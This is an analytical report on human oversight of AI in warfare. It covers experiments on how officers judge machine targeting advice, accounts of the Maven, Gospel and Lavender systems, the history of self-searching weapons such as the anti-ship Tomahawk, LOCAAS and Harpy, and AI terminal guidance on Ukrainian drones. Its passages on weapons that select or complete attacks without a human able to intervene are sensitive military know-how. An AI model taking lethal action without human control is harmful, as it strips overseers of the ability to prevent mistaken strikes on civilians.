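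Explanations could also lead people to approve bad recommendations. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found that more information closed the gap between human and machine, and they describe this as encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. But this is an improvement only if people become more willing to approve good recommendations and no more willing to approve bad ones. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that civilian research on explanations contains many contradictions. The same explanations made users more confident in one system and more doubtful in another, and users overloaded with information sometimes gave up and deferred to the machine.

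Schneier (2026) posted the study's abstract on his security blog as *AI for Military Support*. One reader was struck by the contrast with reports from Gaza, where Israeli personnel had supposedly approved targets in as little as 20 seconds, and asked whether soldiers behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

### Maven in American units

The United States uses the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reporting that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues describe this as cutting targeting time by a factor of 100, but the figure may instead refer to the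 reduction in staff, since 2,000 is 100 times 20.

They also cite a Bloomberg report on the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran. US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, instead of the hours or days it took before, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

Neither account measures how people responded to Maven's recommendations. That would require knowing how many recommendations reviewers rejected, how many rejected targets were real, and how many approved targets were not. The 18th Airborne Corps comparison comes closest because it covers performance as well as staffing, but a unit could match an older targeting cell's overall performance while making different mistakes.

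### Gospel and Lavender

Much more is public about two systems Israel has used in Gaza, although most of it comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account, a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, relies on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

The Gospel recommends military targets such as tunnels and rockets, based on intercepted communications, satellite images and other data. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to a "target bank". Lavender scores Palestinians on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number can raise the score.

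Accounts differ on how long people spent checking Lavender's output. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* recounts that the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call first revealed the system in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was male. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, noted that the original article named none of its sources.

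The Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In its statement to the Guardian, it also said it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. The denial is hard to reconcile with the scoring system that three people described to the Post, unless the IDF meant that a score is not an identification until an officer accepts it.

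According to the Post, vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in arguing that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But the Post also reported that the IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another source said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, the same check that supposedly took 20 seconds.

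So the accounts may describe different units, weeks or stages of the work. An analyst could spend an hour adding someone to a list, and another officer could spend 20 seconds confirming the target before a strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) likewise describes the military's version and the sources' version as at least partly compatible. Nobody has published a record of how long reviewers took across thousands of cases, or of how many recommendations they turned down.

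Writers sometimes use the number of targets in place of that record. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean studies, argues that the sheer number of strikes suggests humans were not meaningfully in control at every stage. Whether it does depends on how many people were checking the targets. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by the reader of Schneier's blog, puts the number of targets from Lavender in the early weeks at more than 37,000. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. The table assumes that all 300 did nothing but vet Lavender's targets for eight hours a day.

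| Time spent on each target | Total work | Days for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 0.1 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 0.8 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 15 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 |

The real capacity was lower, because the soldiers also had to handle the Gospel's recommendations and many of them had other jobs. Still, the volume of targets alone does not seem to have forced anybody to stop after 20 seconds. If reviewers did stop there, it was probably because their commanders allowed it or because of their own habits. Spending five hours on each person, however, would have taken most of a season.

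### Speed gained and judgement lost

Targeting can get faster without involving less human judgement. Suppose analysts take ten hours to find a target and an officer takes one hour to review it. If software finds the target in six minutes and the officer still takes an hour, the whole process is ten times faster and the review is unchanged. Reports that Maven reduced hours to minutes therefore don't show whether officers still review targets as carefully or barely look at them.

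The trouble starts when targets arrive faster than people can review them. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day. That is an increase of about 730 times. To give every target the same attention as before, the military would need 730 times as many hours of review, unless it discarded most of the recommendations or the software also made reviewing quicker. (Kohavi was boasting about the system, so the figures may be generous.)

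The software can make review quicker in legitimate ways, for instance by putting all the relevant evidence on one screen. A former officer told the Post that image recognition cut a week of searching satellite photographs to 30 minutes. Analysts can exercise good judgement about a photograph that shows digging without also looking through a thousand photographs of unchanged fields.

Other shortcuts left out information a careful reviewer would have wanted. One soldier described estimating how many people were in about 50 buildings by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider bombing. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. The soldier thought that without AI the military might have phoned residents to check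 whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

Reports for senior commanders also didn't distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from people, though analysts could click through to the underlying data. Participants in the Israeli experiment were warier of the software than of human officers, but such wariness would provide little protection here, because commanders couldn't tell from the reports which findings came from software.

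The IDF told the Post that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced collateral damage. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, agreed that they were a "game-changer" for pace but doubted that they were one for quality. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also judges that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. An internal audit found that one language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer, which supports some of these doubts. But it is hard to tell how much of the death toll to attribute to the software, because the rules also changed. According to Mimran, the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant in 2014. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence puts the figure in the recent war at about 15 for a low-level militant. People set that limit, though software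 may have made it easier to apply on a large scale.

Shereshevsky worries more about another effect of speed, which could occur even if officers reviewed every target carefully. The laws of war permit but don't require attacks on enemy forces, and armies have usually left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or strike them all. In work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, he argues that software removes this practical limit and so brings armies closer to the maximum destruction the law allows. One remedy they propose is to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. He also leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would show more restraint without the software, or would bomb as many targets as their human analysts could find.

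If he is right, better-calibrated reviewers would not solve the problem. They would approve a larger number of correctly identified targets.

### Approving advice and vetoing a weapon

Almost all of this evidence is about people deciding whether to accept advice. The cadets chose an answer, the Israeli personnel approved or rejected a strike, and the reviewers of Gospel and Lavender decided whether to approve a target. Lushenko asked about autonomous weapons, but only how much officers trusted them. None of these people had to stop a weapon that was already acting, which a supervisor on the loop may have to do.

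Civilian research has a similar gap. Ziadeh and Knoche use a ten-level scale of automation. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries out the action if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. The studies they discuss in which software performed a whole analysis were at levels 4 and 5. Even at those levels, researchers disagreed about whether experts showed automation bias.

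Results from approval tasks may not carry over to vetoes, because doing nothing blocks the machine's action in an approval task but allows it under a veto. Suppose that an officer recognises 80% of a machine's mistakes, never doubts it when it is right, and presses the necessary button in time on 70% of occasions. These figures are invented, and they are the same for both kinds of task.

| | Officer must approve | Officer must veto |
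|---|---|---|
| Machine wrongly targets a friendly aircraft | Fires in 14% of cases | Fires in 44% of cases |
| Machine correctly targets a missile | Fails to fire in 30% of cases | Always fires |

If the officer must approve each attack, the friendly aircraft is in danger only when the officer misses the mistake and approves in time, a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. If the system attacks unless the officer vetoes it, the danger rises to 44%, because the aircraft is safe only when the officer spots the mistake and reacts in time (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%). An experiment that found the officer well calibrated when approving targets would not reveal this difference.

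Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for the same harm caused by action. An officer who would hesitate to approve a doubtful shot may therefore also hesitate to stop a system from taking one. This tendency had little chance to appear in the aircraft task because participants had to enter a final answer whenever they received advice.

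The experiments were easier than supervision in two other ways. Participants identified the aircraft before receiving advice, so they could compare it with their own judgment, whereas a supervisor often sees the machine's classification first. The advice was also wrong half the time, while Patriot operators could serve through a whole war without seeing a mistaken launch. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. If that holds for weapons, the cadets' error rate could be well above 8% after months of watching a system that is nearly always right.

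Researchers could test much of this with the existing aircraft task. They could assign some participants to approve each shot and others to stop it before a countdown ends, and have the software err once in several hundred rounds instead of every other round. The results would be useful soon, since American targeting doctrine already describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

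## Weapons built to search for their own targets

Unlike the supervisor of a human-on-the-loop system, the crew that fired a Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the 1980s could not veto its attack. The missile flew to where an enemy ship was expected to be, searched the area and attacked what it found. The United States withdrew it after about ten years. The US Air Force tested LOCAAS, a small weapon that could find vehicles on its own, but the Pentagon never put it into service. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, was sold abroad, but Scharre and Horowitz listed only four foreign buyers.

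### How far a ship can move

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to reach the spot where somebody saw an enemy ship, and the ship can sail at 30 knots (30 nautical miles an hour). When the missile arrives, the ship may be anywhere within 30 × 0.5 = 15 nautical miles of that spot, an area of π × 15², or about 700 square nautical miles. Half an hour is realistic for the Tomahawk, which flew at about 475 knots and needed 32 minutes to cover 250 nautical miles.

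The sighting may also be old by the time the missile is launched. Hess and Holland write in *Before and After Outlaw Shark*, a history of the US Navy's efforts to target distant ships, that reports typically took 20 minutes or more to reach a crew in the 1970s and early 1980s. New reports on the same ship came once or twice an hour at most. The table adds the reporting delay to the missile's flight time. Its last column assumes, for illustration, one uninvolved ship per 200 square nautical miles.

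| Age of sighting at launch | Age when missile arrives | Radius | Area to search | Uninvolved ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 nautical miles | 707 square nautical miles | About 4 |
| 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 25 nautical miles | 1,963 square nautical miles | About 10 |
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 45 nautical miles | 6,362 square nautical miles | About 32 |

The search area grows with the square of the time since the sighting, so a sighting three times as old means searching nine times as much sea. The circle is a worst case, because a commander who knows the ship's heading can rule out much of it. The Navy estimated course and speed between reports, but a ship that suspects an attack can turn.

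### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The Navy put the missile on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals. The crew fired it toward the target with an estimate of the range. Andreas Parsch's online directory of American missiles describes the rest of the flight in *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The missile began to weave from side to side some distance before the target's expected position. Its passive receiver picked up radar signals from ships, while its own radar locked on to a target. The missile then flew just above the waves to the ship, sometimes climbing briefly to get a better fix or turning to strike from an unexpected side.

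Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, an article on a naval history blog, explains that the fuel needed for the search pattern cut the missile's useful range from about 450 nautical miles to 250. That left roughly 200 nautical miles of flying for the search. If the radar could sweep a strip 10 nautical miles wide (an invented figure), the missile could search 2,000 square nautical miles. That is just enough to cover the area where the ship could be if the sighting was 20 minutes old at launch, but less than a third of the area if it was an hour old. Even these estimates are generous, because the ship would keep moving during the search.

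The missile also had to find the right ship. A freighter can produce a strong radar echo too, so the Navy relied on the passive receiver to recognise the target's radar signals, which worked only if the target was transmitting. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the receiver could recognise only a radar carried by the Soviet Moskva class of helicopter carriers, which would have been a strange choice because the Soviets built just two. A crew could also plan the missile's path to avoid neutral ships it knew about, but Hess and Holland write that the sensors of the time did not show all the other vessels near a target.

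Naval Gazing reports the results of a 1980s simulation in which the Navy aimed for 90% of missiles to hit the intended ship.

| Result | Missiles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended ship | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Apparently hit no ship | 61 | 44% |
| Total | 139 | 100% |

The blog doesn't describe how the simulation arranged the ships or how many neutral ones it included, so the 6% can't be applied to real attacks at sea. But the low success rate fits other work from the period. In *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, Nyland (1979) modelled attacks for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which the attacker was unsure which ship was which. He found that this confusion limited the missiles more than the defenders' ability to shoot them down did.

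Whether the missile was fully autonomous is partly a matter of later interpretation. Scharre and Horowitz class it with weapons that choose their own targets, as does CNAS. But the crew fired it at a ship that somebody had detected, so one could also call it a homing missile with an unusually long range. In the simulation, more than three times as many missiles hit some other enemy ship as hit the one they were fired at, so the crew's intention doesn't settle the question.

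The Navy retired the missile in the early 1990s, having never used it in combat, and converted the stock to attack targets on land.

### LOCAAS

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers, then drove away to hide. The United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to find such launchers. It was a jet-powered munition about a metre long that weighed around 90 pounds. According to Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System*, it could fly over the battlefield at 750 feet and 200 knots for about half an hour.

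An attack was to go as follows:

1. An aircraft or a rocket releases the munition, which flies to a search area that a person has chosen.
2. A laser radar scans the ground and measures the shapes of objects.
3. Software compares each shape with a library of approved targets and ignores anything that does not match.
4. If a shape matches, the software picks the point to hit and sets the warhead to suit the target. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, the warhead could form a long rod, a slug or a spray of fragments, depending on how hard the target was.
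5. The munition attacks.

In 1998, the Air Force Research Laboratory planned a weapon that could find and destroy "the entire spectrum of ground mobile targets" in relevant weather and terrain. Recognizing all of these targets is much harder than recognizing only missile launchers, because many military vehicles resemble civilian trucks from some angles.

The commander also faced a problem similar to the one at sea. CNAS gives LOCAAS a range of 70 miles and a search area of 62 square miles at that distance. At 200 knots, the flight would take about 18 minutes. A launcher driving at 30 miles an hour could be 9 miles away by then, anywhere in a circle of about 260 square miles. That is four times the area the munition could search, though the launcher would probably keep to roads, which would make the search easier.

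In a March 2003 test, LOCAAS searched for a target by itself and destroyed it, according to Parsch's *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (2006). Lockheed Martin, the developer, then added a two-way satellite link so that an operator could intervene, because attacks without that option were undesirable in many situations. *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) describes a demonstration programme in which the link was meant to let one operator monitor and control several munitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in one flight with an operator in the loop, the munition flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes while it searched for targets and reported them.

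The Pentagon never fielded it. CNAS attributes this to leaders' fear of unintended attacks, which grew with the size of the search area and the length of the mission. This makes sense, because a munition that scans twice as many civilian trucks will make, on average, about twice as many mistakes if its error rate stays the same. CNAS adds that a data link could have solved the problem but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to jam or hack.

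This account appeared in 2021, long after the tests, and it explains the decision partly by quoting Directive 3000.09. The directive dates from 2012, so it may reflect a worry that officials already had, but it can't be why Lockheed Martin added a link before 2006. Lockheed Martin's choice is better evidence, since it shows that the company expected buyers to want an operator while the programme was still running. But loss of control doesn't fully explain the decision, because the Pentagon also turned down the version with an operator.

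### Harpy and Harop

The Harpy attacks air defence radars, which reveal their position because they have to transmit to find aircraft. It carries a receiver for these transmissions, and if it picks up a signal that meets its criteria, it follows the signal down to its source and explodes.

A radar signal is also easy to define. It has a frequency, a pulse length and a repetition rate, which a receiver can measure and compare with those of known enemy radars. These properties stay much the same whether the radar is in a forest or a desert. A vehicle's appearance changes with the viewing angle, its load and any camouflage, and a civilian may drive the same model of truck as a soldier. People are harder still to classify, as the Korean sentry guns showed.

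But a receiver can identify a radar without showing what is around the radar. A radar next to a hospital emits the same signal as one in an empty field. Opposing armies may also own the same model, and then the signal would not show which side is using it.

The crew can switch the radar off, but this is less of a problem for the Harpy than for the much faster HARM, because the Harpy can circle until the radar comes back on. If the crew leaves the radar off for fear of the Harpy, the attackers still benefit, because the radar can't track their aircraft. A Tomahawk that found no ship was worse value for money, although Naval Gazing suggests that the constant threat of one might have disrupted Soviet operations.

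Scharre and Horowitz list Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers of the Harpy. China reportedly reverse-engineered its own version. The Harpy's targets are easy to define, which may help explain why these countries accepted it, but this is an inference from how the weapon works, and the buyers are not on record as saying so. An easily defined target was not enough for the United States, which developed a loitering anti-radar weapon called Tacit Rainbow with the same kind of target but never deployed it.

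Israel's later Harop adds a camera and a video link, which let an operator look at a possible target and decide whether to attack.

| | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Finds targets by | Radar signals | Radar signals or video |
| Can attack a radar that has stopped transmitting | Not by its signal | Yes, if the operator can see it |
| Who selects the target | Software | Operator, or software in autonomous use |
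| Can someone check for civilians before impact | No | Yes, if the link works and the picture is clear |
| Effect of jamming the link | None, as it needs no link | Operator may lose the picture and control |

Besides restraining the Harop, an operator watching its video can find targets that the Harpy's receiver would miss, such as a parked launcher. An army might therefore buy the Harop for its usefulness rather than out of moral doubts about the Harpy. The link to an operator didn't make the older approach obsolete, since the Harpy NG, a new version of the radar-hunting weapon, came out eleven years after the Harop.

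### What held these weapons back

Of the possible explanations, poor target information is best supported by evidence from the time, at least for the Tomahawk. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the missile in its 1981 report *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* and said that the Navy's ability to find, classify and target ships over the horizon was seriously limited, and that identification was especially weak. An article published by the Naval Submarine League points out that submarines also risked giving themselves away when they tried to make sure they received the necessary information.

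The Tomahawk's longer flight created most of the extra uncertainty about where its target would be, since its radar seeker was very similar to that of the shorter-range Harpoon. At the Tomahawk's speed, a missile would cover the Harpoon's range of 60 nautical miles in under 8 minutes. By then, a ship sailing at 30 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 45 square nautical miles, compared with 700 for the Tomahawk's longer flight. Hatch, Luber and Walker's *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* shows both American and allied forces using the Harpoon in 1992, around the time the Navy was giving up the anti-ship Tomahawk.

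Poor information is a less certain explanation for the withdrawal. The U.S. Naval Institute says the missile was short-lived because the fleet could not target ships at several hundred miles. But Hess and Holland write that by the later 1980s, new satellites were reporting friendly, hostile and neutral ships within seconds. Hess had helped develop the targeting system and may have judged it generously. The accounts are partly compatible, because the Navy needed ten years to take the receiving equipment from design to full deployment. By then, the Navy had largely solved the targeting problem, but it had lost its main reason for doing so because the Soviet Union was sending far fewer warships to distant waters. Most Tomahawks had also become land-attack missiles.

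Cost mattered for the Tomahawk too. GAO put the programme cost at about $4.4 million per missile, compared with $886,000 for the Harpoon. If the simulation was realistic, the Navy would have needed about eight Tomahawks, or $36 million worth, for each hit on the intended ship. Programme costs normally include development, so an extra missile would have cost less than $4.4 million. But the cost of a wasted weapon is a poor explanation for LOCAAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory set a ceiling of $30,000 on its average production cost, which is cheap for a weapon that might destroy a missile launcher.

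The evidence that fear of losing control held a weapon back is stronger for LOCAAS than for the Tomahawk. In 1981, GAO mainly questioned whether the Navy needed the missiles, could afford enough of them and could aim them. It did not list the missile choosing its own target as a separate objection. People at the time worried about hitting neutral ships, but they treated this as a targeting problem to solve with better sensors. It was later writers, such as those at CNAS, who placed the Tomahawk in a history of military caution about autonomy.

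Data links gave commanders another way to hit a moving target. The Block IV Tomahawk, in service since 2004, can receive new coordinates by satellite in flight. In a January 2015 test described in C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015), a surveillance aircraft sent a ship's position to a control centre in California, which updated the missile before the missile hit the ship. If the last update arrives one minute before impact, a ship at 30 knots can move only half a nautical mile. The area it could be in is then less than one square nautical mile, 1/900 of the area after 30 minutes without an update.

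This is a strong reason not to build another missile like the anti-ship Tomahawk, as long as the aircraft survives and the enemy can't jam the link. It can't explain why the Navy withdrew the original, because the Block IV arrived about a decade later.

Rivalry within the Navy also weakened support for the anti-ship Tomahawk. Engel, in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, a study for the US Naval War College, writes that admirals from the aircraft carriers opposed the missile because it threatened the role of their planes. In 1973, even its supporters admitted that they had no urgent military need for it and promoted it as a cheap by-product of a nuclear missile. According to Hess and Holland, some aviators also resisted satellite targeting because they feared it would weaken the case for patrol aircraft. This fits Horowitz's argument that innovations spread slowly when they disrupt an organisation.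 But the opponents failed to keep the missile out of service, so their resistance better explains why it struggled for support than why it disappeared.

### Missiles that search again

The United States is developing or buying several missiles that would do part of the search themselves. The Maritime Strike Tomahawk has a new seeker for moving ships, though Parsch notes that its details are not public. The missile had no operational tests in fiscal year 2024, according to *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The Army is working on a version of its Precision Strike Missile that can hit moving ships. Another version may carry swarms of loitering munitions, according to TWZ's *Hunt for New Lower Cost Strike Missile with 1000 Kilometer Range Underway*.

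The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, comes closest to correcting the old Tomahawk's main weakness. According to the maritime news site gCaptain, it can pick out a specific ship in a group or a busy shipping lane while relying less on outside surveillance and satellite navigation. It also has a data link. If it works as described, a commander could choose one warship and expect the missile to ignore the freighters around it. American policy would probably class that use as semi-autonomous, but the missile would be autonomous if a commander sent it to attack any warship of a certain type.

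CIMSEC (2024), the Center for International Maritime Security, argues that missiles should also search together. A group could spread out over a large area and share what it found, so a fleet could fire sooner and with less information. If each missile could sweep 2,000 square nautical miles, as in the earlier example, four could cover 8,000, enough if the target was last seen an hour before launch. But at the density assumed in the table, that area would also contain about 32 uninvolved ships. More missiles would improve the chance of finding the enemy, but freighters would be safer only if the seekers could tell them from warships.

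## Drones in Ukraine that continue when the radio link is lost

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a pilot finds the target on live video, and software steers the last few hundred metres, where the radio link is likely to fail. The pilot still chooses the target but doesn't control the end of the attack. The Tomahawk, by contrast, searched for its own target because nobody knew exactly where the target would be. By late 2026, some drones in Ukraine were also searching for targets themselves.

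### Why the link fails near the target

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, usually until it crashes into the target. It needs a two-way radio link to receive the pilot's commands and send back the video.

Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. She describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Even a weak jammer can overpower the pilot's signal because it is so close to the drone. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 250 metres from it, the jammer is 40 times closer, so at equal transmitting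 power its signal is 1,600 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Better antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but the link still becomes more likely to fail as the drone approaches the jammer.

Terrain can also interrupt the link, because hills and buildings come between the drone and the pilot as the drone descends. A pilot can fly well for 10 kilometres and lose control for the last 300 metres, which the drone covers in 15 seconds at 20 metres per second. Signal delays cause misses even without jamming. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck driving at 10 metres per second moves 20 to 30 metres.

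Software that guides a drone's final approach doesn't help if jamming cuts the radio link before the pilot gets close enough to see a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company who complained in 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of near targets. Drones therefore lost contact soon after launch.

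### Marking a target and choosing one

Terminal guidance addresses the loss of control at the end of the flight. An attack usually goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen.
3. The software follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it.
4. The drone completes the attack whether or not the link survives. In at least one system, the pilot can make small corrections while it does.

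The software can follow an object without identifying it. Automatic target recognition, a separate function, compares the picture with examples and labels what it finds as, say, a tank or a minivan. A drone can have either function without the other.

| Type of drone | Who finds the target | Who chooses it | Who steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
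| With terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| With terminal guidance and recognition | Software suggests, pilot checks | Pilot | Software |
| Searches by itself | Software | Software | Software |

People call the last three types "AI drones", but only the last type chooses its own target. The middle two resemble a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft, and American policy classes such missiles as semi-autonomous. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns that "autonomous" in Ukraine often describes pre-programmed automation.

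Terminal guidance can still affect how well the pilot chooses a target. If a jammer has a radius of 300 metres, the pilot has to mark the target from further away than that. A vehicle 500 metres away looks a tenth as wide as one 50 metres away and fills a hundredth as much of the picture. A pilot with a good link can keep looking and turn away at the last moment, but one who expects jamming has to commit earlier, with a worse view. From 500 metres, a drone flying at 20 metres per second takes another 25 seconds to reach the target. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, there may be no way to call off the attack.

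### What the hit rates are worth

The best-known figures come from Bondar's interviews. She writes that guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. She calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right only if the original rate was near 20%, since a rise from 10% would be at least sevenfold.

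The benefit of guidance depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told Bondar that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. For those pilots, a 70 to 80% success rate with guidance would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

The other early figures come from a manufacturer or from small trials. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, told UNITED24 Media in September 2025 that his system had made strikes two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a report in Le Monde, says the first ten test launches with this system all hit. Those ten hits do not establish a hit rate above 70–80%, because a drone with a true rate of 80% would hit ten times in a row about one time in nine.

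In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published the results of a more systematic trial in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. (Brave1 is the government's defence-technology programme.) Each drone flew 2 kilometres, locked on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and tried to hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Makers passed if they hit the vehicle in two of three attempts, and six of the seven did. If every drone had a true hit rate of 80%, about 6.3 of the seven makers would pass on average. At 70%, about 5.5 would pass. The results are consistent with Bondar's figures, although a drone that hit only half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing. The published scenario mentions neither jamming nor decoys.

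Combat figures from the same year suggest that the 10–20% baseline is out of date, at least for the best units. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that this branch of the Ukrainian military flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November and hit 188,145 targets, or about 43 targets per 100 missions. The total includes other kinds of drone, and one mission may hit several targets, so this figure isn't a hit rate for FPV drones. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from software.

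### Whether the modules pay for themselves

The Fourth Law told Bondar that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. The cheapest attack drones cost $400, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The table combines these prices with rates from Bondar's interviews. The last row assumes, for illustration, that guidance works half as well as her interviewees said.

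| Drone and pilot | Price | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, typical pilot | $400 | 15% | 6.7 | $2,667 |
| No guidance, highly skilled pilot | $400 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| Guidance working as claimed | $500 | 75% | 1.3 | $667 |
| Guidance working half as well | $500 | 37.5% | 2.7 | $1,333 |

For a typical pilot, a $100 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15% to about 19%. A highly skilled pilot could reasonably refuse the module if it worked only half as well as claimed. RBC-Ukraine reports that early users were sceptical, and this may be one reason why. It may also be one reason why the technology did not spread at once, even though it seemed good value.

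AI guidance had barely spread in 2024. Bondar found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones produced. She warned that the real number might be much higher, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of tests, called the technology "raw" and said it worked poorly on front-line drones. Drones lost moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Three months earlier, Bondar had reported that recognition software was locking on at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Both accounts rely on people in the drone business, so they may disagree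 because they describe different products. The September 2026 trial tested two of the disputed abilities, tracking a moving vehicle and locking on from 500 metres. Most makers had both by then.

### How far guidance had spread by late 2026

Nobody has published the share of Ukrainian drones that carry guidance in 2026. The Ministry of Defence said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not say how many there were. The total number of drone strikes puts some limits on that figure. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) gives the ministry's monthly counts of verified strikes, which rose from about 105,800 in January to about 252,460 in August. The table shows what a tenfold increase would mean for three invented starting points, if the ministry was comparing January with August.

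| AI-guided share of strikes in January | AI-guided strikes in January | AI-guided strikes in August | Share in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 529 | 5,290 | 2% |
| 5% | 5,290 | 52,900 | 21% |
| 20% | 21,160 | 211,600 | 84% |

The AI-guided share of strikes would have roughly quadrupled in each case, because drone strikes of all kinds more than doubled. The share cannot have been above 24% in January, because AI-guided strikes would then have outnumbered all drone strikes in August. So even if half of the drones bought in 2025 had guidance, crews made far fewer than half of their hits with it in January. A drone that has the software may still fly without using it, because crews decide on each mission whether to switch it on, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026).

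Trench Art, a military commentary site, describes AI guidance as widespread by 2026. It dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Even the figure in the middle row of the table, 52,900 strikes a month, would justify calling AI guidance widespread.

### Cables instead of software

Ukraine and Russia have also adopted a much simpler answer to jamming. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, so its pilot can send commands and receive video without radio. The Institute for the Study of War writes that both countries turned to these drones while machine vision was still unreliable, with Russia ahead. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts their share in April at 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that they went from about a fifth of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard to 70%.

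Better radios are another alternative. In 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence tested a new type of FPV drone that attacked targets up to 25 kilometres away under several kinds of jamming.

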